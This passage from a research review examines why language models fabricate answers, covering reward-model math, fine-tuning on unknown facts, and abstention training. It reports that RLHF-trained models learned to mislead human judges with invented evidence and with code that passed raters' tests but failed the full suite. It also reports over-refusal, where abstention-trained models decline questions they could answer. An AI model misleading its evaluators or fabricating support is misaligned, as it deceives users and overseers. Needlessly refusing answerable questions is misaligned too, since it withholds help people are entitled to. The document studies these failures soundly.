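The same paper gives some evidence on questions without a supplied text, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues trained models to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. They ran the 817 questions with a few example questions and answers, and again with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The table shows the results for the largest models, with the false and uninformative shares calculated from the published scores.

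| Model (175 billion parameters) | Instruction to abstain | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| SFT | No | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| PPO without pretraining mixed in | No | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| InstructGPT | No | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-3 | Yes | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| SFT | Yes | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
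| PPO without pretraining mixed in | Yes | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| InstructGPT | Yes | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

Without the instruction, both RL models gave far fewer false answers and many more useful ones than the SFT model, and they almost never gave uninformative replies. With the instruction, the SFT model gave false answers much less often than InstructGPT, mainly because it abstained on most questions. The PPO model without the pretraining mix gave the fewest false answers both with and without the instruction, so human preferences alone can't explain InstructGPT's poor result.

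These gains don't prove that RLHF stops fabrication, because a question about a misconception may only require the model to choose a true answer it has already stored over a popular false one. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) later observed that the conventional sequence of SFT and then RL failed to improve factual accuracy and often led to more false statements, and they looked for causes in both stages.

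### Why preferences need not penalise guesses

Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when collecting the training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that gave truthfulness less weight than the final evaluation did.

Even when contractors put truth first, they can penalise only the errors they notice. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, but a contractor may not realise that a plausible date or citation needs expertise to judge. To limit costs, only one contractor judged most comparisons, and when several judged the same outputs, they agreed about 73% of the time.

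The fitting procedure adds a problem of its own. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the reward model minimises

−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))].

The difference between two rewards is then the logarithm of the odds that a contractor prefers one output to the other. If contractors prefer A to B in a share s of comparisons, a well-fitted reward model gives A a reward log[s/(1 − s)] higher than B's. This difference depends only on s, so it doesn't reflect how bad the consequences of choosing B would be.

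Suppose contractors prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 60% of the time because many wrong answers look right. The correct answer then has a reward lead of log 19, or about 2.94, over "I don't know", which leads the wrong answer by about 0.41. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering when 2.94p > 0.41(1 − p), or when p exceeds about 12%. If contractors spotted errors more reliably and preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer 95% of the time, the threshold would rise to 50%. If they preferred the wrong answer more often than not, guessing would always earn more reward on average than "I don't know".

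A stricter threshold is almost impossible to reach this way. For the model to answer only when it is 90% sure, the reward for "I don't know" would have to exceed the reward for a wrong answer by nine times 2.94. Contractors would have to prefer "I don't know" by odds of about 320 billion to one, which no set of comparisons could establish. A developer who writes the reward by hand can instead set the penalty for a wrong answer to nine times the credit for a correct one.

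This calculation optimistically assumes that the reward model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train every model, including the one with 175 billion, which had probably stored many facts that the reward model had not. If the reward model can't distinguish the true birthday from 3 July, both dates get the same reward, and p drops out of the calculation. The model then maximises its reward by giving a date whenever the reward model scores dates above "I don't know", however unlikely the date is to be correct.

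The RL stage can magnify a slight preference. In the exact solution of the penalised objective given earlier, a reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds of the higher-reward reply over the other by exp(Δ/β), and Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If contractors prefer an answer to an abstention only 52.5% of the time, the corresponding reward gap is 0.1, which multiplies the odds of answering by about 148. A model that had abstained on half of such questions would then answer more than 99% of them. Training may not reach this solution, and the pretraining mixed into InstructGPT changes it, but the shift from abstaining to answering is consistent with the near-disappearance of uninformative replies in the TruthfulQA results.

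The same amplification can damage calibration. Suppose the model gives one date for the birthday a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the reward model happens to score the first 0.1 higher. The exact solution puts 99.6% on the first date, although training has added no evidence about which date is right. This may partly explain why Kadavath and colleagues found their RLHF models worse calibrated than the models they started from.

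Asking contractors to reward expressions of doubt does not solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, then fabricated a claim that "some experts" believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. These examples show that a model can learn the wording of uncertainty without learning when it is uncertain, but they don't show how common such replies were, because the researchers chose the prompts to illustrate weaknesses.

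### Wrong answers that people accept

If raters reward whatever looks right, RL may make wrong answers look better without making them less common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing models before and after RL, using tasks with known answers.

In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to imitate human answers and arguments. They then ran PPO separately with two reward models. One learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. The other learned from human judgements of answers and arguments in this task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with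 the passage available.

The programming task used a different 7B model and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing each problem's two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The correlation between the reward and the students' judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between human judges.

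The researchers drew 250 questions for each task. In the table, the error rate is the share of all outputs that people misjudged. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RL.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after RL | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
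| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, people judging the model after RL did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RL (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

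Readers' comments suggest that the question-answering models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence after RL. Wen and colleagues found that the models had also fabricated evidence before RL, but those inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case after RL, the model backed a wrong answer about open-access journals with statistics that the researchers describe as fabricated, and a reader accepted the answer because of them. In programming, the models wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, but still failed the full set of tests.

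The experiment measures how easily people detect an error once the model has made it. It provides little evidence about how often RLHF leads a model to fabricate, because the models had to choose an answer and could not abstain, and the passage contained the information they needed. More time or expertise might also reduce the effect, although Wen and colleagues argue that much of the feedback companies collect comes from untrained users who may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

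It is uncertain how large the effect would be in ordinary RLHF. If the LessWrong review is right about the bugs in the paper's code, the percentages in the table are poor estimates of what a properly built system would do. Wen and colleagues offer one check on their implementation. When they rewarded correctness itself instead of using the flawed rewards, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests the optimisation worked, but it can't rule out faults in the reward models used for the main results.

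### The method and the reward

The run with the correctness reward is also relevant to the dispute between SFT and RL. It used the same kind of training as the other runs, but its results differed because its reward measured something else. In Jiang and colleagues' definition, the reward can be a rule that developers write or a function learned from data, and RL trains the model to increase whichever one is used. Results for RLHF therefore reflect both RL and the particular model of human approval it was combined with.

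InstructGPT's higher hallucination rate is evidence against relying on that combination. But its reward had no fixed penalty for a false answer, so neither that rate nor its better TruthfulQA scores test the remedy Schulman proposed. Wen and colleagues used a correctness reward, but it was binary, so it would not have favoured "I don't know" over a wrong answer even if their models could have given that response.

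## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

Schulman's example of the Han Solo film implies that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it doesn't know should make it give more false answers to other questions. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, had already found that fine-tuning on facts has a harmful side effect, which outweighs the benefits beyond a certain point. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested that prediction more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first sorting the training questions by how well the model knew the answers.

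### Sorting questions by what the model knows

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pretrained model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To grade a question, they gave it to the model in ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

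| Grade | Most probable answer, over ten prompts | Randomly sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

The researchers graded the question "Where is Benedict located?" as unknown because the model never gave the reference answer, Hubbard County. Its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The grading required an exact match, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if it was worded differently. The researchers checked 100 answers that didn't match and found that 90 were wrong.

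They then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown questions varied from none to all. No person, place or other entity appeared in both the training and test questions, so a newly learned fact couldn't help the model on the test. A drop in the test score therefore meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

### The damage comes late in training

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples barely reduced accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned every example, and its accuracy was lower when the training set contained more unknown facts. Training for that long lowered accuracy only slightly when the unknown examples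 were left out.

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the training set is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4.2 points. That matches the fall they observed in this case, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across their runs.

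The regression treats the three known grades as one. To compare all four grades, Gekhman and colleagues trained separate models for each grade, using 6,142 examples of that grade alone. The table shows accuracy on the whole test set and on its highly known questions.

| Training examples | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known, best stopping point | Highly known, 50 passes |
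|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model failed on more than 40% of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. With each grade weighted by its number of test questions, the extra training led to about 1,420 fewer correct answers on highly known and maybe known questions and about 200 more on the rest.

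Training on maybe known facts gave better results than training on highly known facts, the ones the model knew most securely. At its best stopping point, the model trained on maybe known facts answered 69.9% of the maybe known test questions correctly, against 60.1% for the one trained on highly known facts. A developer who trains only on highly known facts therefore loses some accuracy.

The model also got worse, though by less, at kinds of question absent from the training data. For instance, training on unknown facts about where places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that weren't grounded in its knowledge, which is close to what Schulman and Goldberg had predicted.

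The researchers warned that early stopping may be a less effective remedy when a dataset combines many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. They tested only one model, but later experiments reproduced the damage in other models, and some found it much earlier in training.

### Little-known facts and the mix of examples

Schulman's account divides facts into those the model has stored and those it hasn't. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on facts the model has seen but stored weakly can do similar harm. In their first simulation, every fact used for fine-tuning had also appeared in pretraining, but fine-tuning on the most common facts gave accuracy about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on the rarest.

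They then fine-tuned Llama 7B on questions about countries, sports and occupations. The correct answers were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor", but one training set asked about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones. For example, the popular set asked for the occupation of Vanessa Angel, and the obscure set asked for that of Edwin Wallock, whose popularity score was less than a thousandth of hers. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model that had learned to say "actor" whenever it saw the word "occupation" would get them wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones, both well above the 20.1% that the model scored without fine-tuning.

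Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to which part of the question the model learns to rely on. If the model has stored little about Edwin Wallock, the word "occupation" helps it predict "actor" more than his name does. They prove that, in a simplified one-layer network, training shifts attention towards the name in proportion to s − p, where s measures how much the name helps to predict the answer and p measures how much the rest of the question helps. For an obscure subject, s − p tends to be negative, so attention moves away from the name. The shift affects every question of the same kind, including questions about people the model has stored facts about. In Llama 7B, attention to names fell after training on obscure subjects.

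The same theory predicts that training on popular facts should reverse this shift in attention. Consistent with this, training on a random half of the data, which included both popular and obscure facts, gave results only slightly worse than training on the half with the most popular facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked more closely at the mix of data. To control exactly which facts the model knew before SFT, they invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university subject and university, and further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,000 of them.

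When the researchers replaced all the training facts of one type, such as university subjects, with unknown ones, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. This happened after only three passes through the data, which they describe as a typical length of training, so stopping early isn't a dependable safeguard. The damage was much milder when some known facts of the same type remained. Even a few unknown facts did serious harm when they were the only examples of their type, so the overall share of unknown facts can be a poor guide to the risk.

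Accuracy also fell on other tasks, by about 17 points on those with similar wording but a different meaning and by less than 7 points on those with the same meaning but different wording.

Dang and colleagues also found that attention to names fell after training on unknown facts, but this doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. When they penalised changes in the output of the attention layers, accuracy on a test of real-world facts recovered substantially, even though attention to the names in the test questions fell further.

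They had more success when they changed the order of training. After training on unknown facts alone, they added known facts at the end, which made up 20% of the data. Accuracy on questions about the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on real-world facts was slightly higher. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well.

### Teaching new facts without losing old ones

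Developers who want a model to learn new facts can't filter out everything it doesn't know. Teaching new facts through fine-tuning looked difficult in experiments with small networks trained from scratch. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on new invented people quickly corrupted what the networks had stored about the people they had learned about earlier.

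In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed that the damage is largely avoidable. They reproduced the earlier result on two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B, using 8,000 facts the model knew well and 8,000 it did not know. With the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on old facts outside the training set peaked at 93% within two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

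Their remedy, called self-distillation, starts with one pass through the known facts, which teaches the model the question format. The researchers save a copy of the model at this point. They then train on known and unknown facts together and penalise the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. In simplified form, training minimises

−log π(y|x) + λ·KL(π₁‖π),

where π₁ is the saved copy and λ sets the weight of the KL penalty, as β does in RLHF. With this penalty, the model learned almost as many new facts as under ordinary SFT, within 1.5 percentage points, but accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak. Penalising changes to the model's weights instead of its predictions didn't work nearly as well.

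If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, developers can update only its attention layers. In the same experiment, a model trained this way learned 1% of the new facts, kept 93% accuracy on the old ones and still learned to answer in the right format.

Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset where most facts appear incidentally. Ordinary SFT on 15,000 of its examples lowered accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from the peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. An automatic judge of answer quality rated self-distillation slightly above ordinary SFT and attention-only training somewhat below it. *Stick to What You Know*, a paper from August 2026, instead matches real instruction data to the model's knowledge, and also reports less hallucination with broad capabilities preserved.

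### Forgetting or a habit of guessing

Kaplan and colleagues also challenged the idea that the lost accuracy comes from a learned habit of guessing. They taught the model the countries of invented places, some with city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others with random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Either way, the model had to learn answers it didn't know, so a general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names, but by no more than 4 with the identifiers.

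They explain this as interference in the model's memory. Suppose the model represents each place as a vector k and each country as a vector u. Learning that a new place belongs to country a changes the score of country y for an old place by roughly

η·⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩·⟨k_new, k_old⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure overlap. If "Bergadena" and Milan have similar vectors, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. A random identifier has much less overlap with Milan and so has little effect. When the researchers made 10,000 place names gradually less city-like, the loss of accuracy shrank in step, from 10.3 points to 2.1.

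This is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. The model might learn to guess when it sees a strange identifier but not when it sees a normal name, and this would produce a similar gradient. More importantly, the test covered only questions the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues, like Gekhman and colleagues, define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question whose answer the model knew before fine-tuning. Such an error is forgetting, or a failure to retrieve a stored fact, rather than fabrication in the sense used here. Preserving a model's knowledge doesn't teach it to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the model trained only on highly known facts forgot almost nothing, but it answered just 0.6% of unknown test questions correctly, and its training data included no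 demonstrations of abstention.

### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested fabrication more directly. They proposed that when a model can't connect training questions with their answers, it learns the single blind guess that does best on average across such questions, and gives that guess when asked another unfamiliar question. SFT penalises a model for assigning low probability to the training answer, so the best blind guess matches how often each answer appears in the unfamiliar examples.

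To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. They classed a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%, and used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. In one training set, the labels were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the familiar questions kept an even spread, but half the unfamiliar ones were labelled B and half C. Training was otherwise the same.

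Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, while the second's moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the correct answer was A or D. Changing the labels on unfamiliar training questions had changed the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions.

This is the habit Goldberg had warned of, in which a model learns the form of an answer without the knowledge behind it.

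Kang and colleagues also used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, to test whether the model could learn to abstain instead. When every demonstration gave the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know", it abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When the researchers put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions as a control, abstention no longer depended on familiarity, which shows that the effect depends on which questions have the label and not just how many.

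Because of the 70% cutoff, the model partly knew many of the "unfamiliar" MMLU questions, and the researchers acknowledge that their account describes completely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. They tested each model on the same kind of question it had trained on, so the results don't show whether abstention learned on trivia would carry over to other kinds of questions, such as medical ones.

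### Where this leaves reinforcement learning

Imitation can therefore cause fabrication even when every demonstration is true, because the demonstrations may contain facts the model doesn't know. How much the model fabricates depends on how long training lasts and what else is in the data. But the same experiments show that SFT can also teach abstention, so they don't establish that developers need RL.

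Kang and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with RL, in which the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option, E. They tried two reward functions, both of which gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One also gave −3 for abstaining, and the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining. The other gave 0 for abstaining, and the model increasingly chose E. Results on TriviaQA followed the same pattern.

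The reward that encouraged guessing differs from a binary reward only in scale, and RL with it produced the same kind of failure as SFT on answers alone. With the other reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%, so training favoured abstaining below that level. In both SFT and RL, the model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions depended on how training treated abstention on those questions.

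These experiments don't show which method better trains a model to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Kang and colleagues didn't measure whether RL produced fewer false answers than SFT with "I don't know" labels when both lost the same number of correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues studied only SFT and left DPO to future work.

It is also unclear whether RL would cause the same loss of old knowledge. On-policy RL rewards answers that the model can already produce, so it would rarely reinforce a correct answer to a question that the model got wrong 170 times out of 170. It should therefore avoid much of the interference that comes from learning new facts, but it would also be a poor way to teach them. If RL did preserve old knowledge better, that might be partly due to the penalty that often keeps an RL model close to its starting point. Self-distillation shows that SFT can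 use a similar penalty.

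## Demonstrations matched to what the model knows

Goldberg doubted that SFT could teach abstention properly, because developers don't know what a model knows. Between November 2023 and January 2024, three groups of researchers published much the same method for finding out. Each group had its model attempt the training questions, compared the attempts with an answer key, and used the results to decide which demonstrations should express ignorance.

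### Writing the labels

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model each training question several times, often ten, with some randomness in the sampling.
2. Compare each attempt with the reference answer and count the correct ones.
3. Choose a cut-off, the share of attempts that must be correct for the question to count as known.
4. For a known question, use one of the model's own correct answers as the demonstration. For any other question, write "I don't know".
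5. Fine-tune the model on these demonstrations with the ordinary SFT objective.

Using the model's own answers in step 4 keeps facts it doesn't know out of the training data. Lin and colleagues later used demonstrations written by the model itself for long answers too.

Suppose a model tries three questions ten times each and gets them right 9, 4 and 0 times. The table shows the demonstrations for each question under three cut-offs, and under an alternative that turns every attempt into a separate demonstration.

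| Correct attempts | Cut-off 1/10 | Cut-off 5/10 | Cut-off 10/10 | One demonstration per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" | 9 answers, 1 "I don't know" |
| 4 of 10 | Answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 4 answers, 6 "I don't know" |
| 0 of 10 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 10 "I don't know" |

Whether the model learns to answer the middle question depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 1/10, training encourages it to answer, though it usually gets the question wrong. At 5/10, it learns to decline, which avoids six wrong answers in ten but gives up four correct ones. At 10/10, it also learns to decline the question it nearly always gets right.

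A cut-off of t has the same effect as a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers in RL. The equivalent penalty is about 0.11 at a cut-off of 1/10 and 1 at 5/10, while no finite penalty is as strict as a cut-off of 10/10. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often the model gets a question right. A question it gets right 90% of the time in the long run has only a 35% chance of passing a 10/10 cut-off, and one it gets right 10% of the time has the same chance of failing a 1/10 cut-off.

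The last column shows most clearly how the new labels change SFT. Demonstrations that always answer can only push up a(x), the probability that the model answers question x. With one demonstration per attempt, and p(x) again the probability that its answer is correct, the choice between answering and abstaining contributes on average

p(x)·log a(x) + (1 − p(x))·log(1 − a(x)),

which is largest when a(x) = p(x). If the model answers a question more often than it gets it right, training now pushes it towards abstaining.

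### Early results

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested the model once on each question. Its main method kept the reference answer in every demonstration and added "I am sure" if the model's attempt was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. The model therefore still trained on facts it didn't know. However, it made only one pass through the data, and Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the damage from such facts comes later in training. A variant replaced the answers to failed questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure". When later papers use R-Tuning as a baseline, they usually use something like this variant.

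The researchers tested the variant on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. Trained with the variant, LLaMA 13B, an open model from 2023, answered 44% of the questions on relations in its training data and got 87% of those right. After ordinary SFT on the reference answers, the same model answered every question and got 67% right. Per 100 questions, the variant cut wrong answers from about 33 to 6, but correct answers also fell, from 67 to 38. The trade-off was better on relations outside the training data, where wrong answers fell from 58 to 7 and correct ones from 42 to 23.

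Zhang and colleagues measured how well the model's confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar ParaRel relations, the 13B model scored 77.3 out of 100 with the main method and 64.1 after ordinary SFT, but the 7B model scored lower with the main method (74.6) than after ordinary SFT (78.1).

They also tried labelling without an answer key. They asked each question ten times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

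u = −Σ f·ln f,

where f is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. Nine identical answers and one different one give u = 0.33, and ten different answers give 2.30. The researchers marked the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. This gave better rankings than the answer key in 8 of 12 comparisons. It suits fabrication, because invented answers tend to vary, as the birthdays did in Kalai and colleagues' example. It would miss a misconception that the model repeats every time.

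In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compared training labels that carry different amounts of information. They took 8,000 TriviaQA questions, balanced between ones Llama 2 13B Chat answered correctly and ones it did not, and sampled ten attempts at each. One version counted a question as known if at least one of the ten attempts was correct. Another used the same cut-off but introduced each known answer with a phrase that matched its success rate, from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain". A third used one demonstration per attempt.

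In the table, the first results column covers questions the model got wrong before training and still could not answer correctly afterwards. The second covers questions it got right before training. The last column also counts replies that expressed doubt but contained the correct answer.

| Version | Declined, still unable to answer | Declined, right before training | Correct answers, all questions |
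|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt that permits abstention | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Cut-off 1/10 | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Cut-off 1/10, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One demonstration per attempt | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

All three trained versions declined more of the questions they couldn't answer than the prompted model did, and gave more correct answers. The version with one demonstration per attempt was the most cautious, perhaps because the researchers tested each model on its most probable reply. For example, after training on the question with 4 correct attempts in 10, the model should give "I don't know" a probability of about 60%, and so reply with it. The share of correct attempts needed for the model to answer is then closer to a half than to a tenth.

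Yang and colleagues also tested fabrication directly by asking the model who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers from 2023. They chose papers whose authors the model could not know, so any name it gave was invented. The original model never declined to answer. The version with a plain 1/10 cut-off declined 34% of the questions, and the version with one demonstration per attempt declined 86%. The latter version also declined 9% of 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered itself.

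Meta used a similar idea when it trained Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took snippets of the pretraining data, prompted Llama 3 to write factual questions about them, sampled its answers, and used Llama 3 to judge how informative those answers were. They used the resulting data to encourage the model to answer questions it had knowledge about and refuse those it was unsure of. Because the questions came from text the model had trained on, a wrong answer would usually mean that the model had failed to retain a fact it had seen.

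At least one small model in the family still gave many wrong answers after this step. Gao, Huang and colleagues (*KARL*, 2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer or abstain on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. The model abstained on 6.0% of the questions and answered 55.3% wrongly. A different prompt might have done better, and these figures can't show how the model would have behaved without Meta's extra data.

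### One set of labels, several training methods

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used one set of labels to compare SFT with other methods. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B Chat and counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. By this standard, the model knew 45% of the 11,313 test questions. The "unknown" 55% therefore included questions it got right nine times out of ten.

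Their baseline was a prompt that told the original model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. For SFT, they trained the model on all the labelled questions, about 79,000. For DPO, they ran SFT on half the data, then sampled new answers to the questions in the other half. On known questions, the preference pairs ranked a correct answer above "I don't know", and on unknown ones they ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

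The researchers also fitted a reward model to pairs of this kind. In best-of-ten sampling, the SFT model wrote ten replies and the reward model picked one. PPO used the reward model to score new replies during training, which makes PPO the only on-policy method of the group.

The table gives correct answers as a share of all test questions and then as a share of known questions. The second figure is an upper limit, because some correct answers were to questions labelled unknown. The next column gives the share of unknown questions the model declined. Truthful replies are correct answers plus abstentions on unknown questions. Unlike the truthfulness score defined earlier, this measure gives no credit for declining a known question.

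| Method | Correct answers, all questions | Known questions answered correctly, at most | Unknown questions declined | Truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.4% | 83% | 54% | 66.9% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 63% | 84% | 74.8% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 87% | 70% | 77.9% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 80% | 74% | 76.5% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 85% | 74% | 79.0% |

SFT declined the most unknown questions but gave the fewest correct answers. DPO declined fewer unknown questions but gave many more correct answers, and its overall score was about 3 points higher. This is some evidence that comparing answers with abstentions helps a model judge more accurately when to abstain than copying labels does. But DPO, PPO and best-of-ten all started from a model that had already learned to abstain through SFT, and best-of-ten needs ten replies for every question. PPO did slightly worse than DPO, so on-policy training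 showed no advantage here. PPO's reward model was trained only on the labelled pairs, and it could not check replies against correct answers during PPO training.

The order changed on Natural Questions, which none of the models had trained on. SFT scored 69.9%, ahead of best-of-ten (68.0%), DPO (66.5%) and PPO (65.2%). Much of this is due to the labels. Only 25% of these questions counted as known to the original model by the ten-out-of-ten standard, so declining was scored as correct on most of them. A model that declined every question would have scored 75.4%, more than any model in the experiment.

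Cheng and colleagues also trained a model on the labels from all ten possible cut-offs, with an instruction before each question stating how cautious to be. This was still SFT, but it let users adjust the model's caution without retraining. At its most cautious setting, the model scored 75.9% on TriviaQA, slightly above ordinary SFT.

### Over-refusal

A strict cut-off only partly explains why SFT lost so many correct answers in this experiment. Cheng and colleagues' fuller breakdown shows that the SFT model declined 43% of the questions labelled known, which it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten and should still have answered. These questions made up 19.2% of the whole test set.

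In 2026, Gao and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions, once with the reference answers and once with R-Tuning. Their version of R-Tuning assigned "I don't know" labels based on the consistency of sampled answers. The model trained on the reference answers (ordinary SFT) never abstained, so its precision equals its share of correct answers.

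| Test questions | SFT, correct | SFT, wrong | R-Tuning, correct | R-Tuning, wrong | R-Tuning, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.0% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 18.4% | 57% |
| TriviaQA | 70.2% | 29.8% | 55.4% | 8.7% | 86% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 53.4% | 46.6% | 27.9% | 6.5% | 81% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 77.6% | 22.4% | 10.3% | 1.9% | 84% |

On Natural Questions, R-Tuning removed 42 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 15 correct ones, which many developers would accept. On ARC-Challenge, it removed 21 wrong answers but lost 67 correct ones. Precision rose only from 78% to 84%, so the model chose which questions to decline not much better than at random. With Qwen2.5 7B, the same training on Natural Questions reduced wrong answers from 69.9% to 3.3%, but also reduced correct ones from 30.1% to 9.3%.

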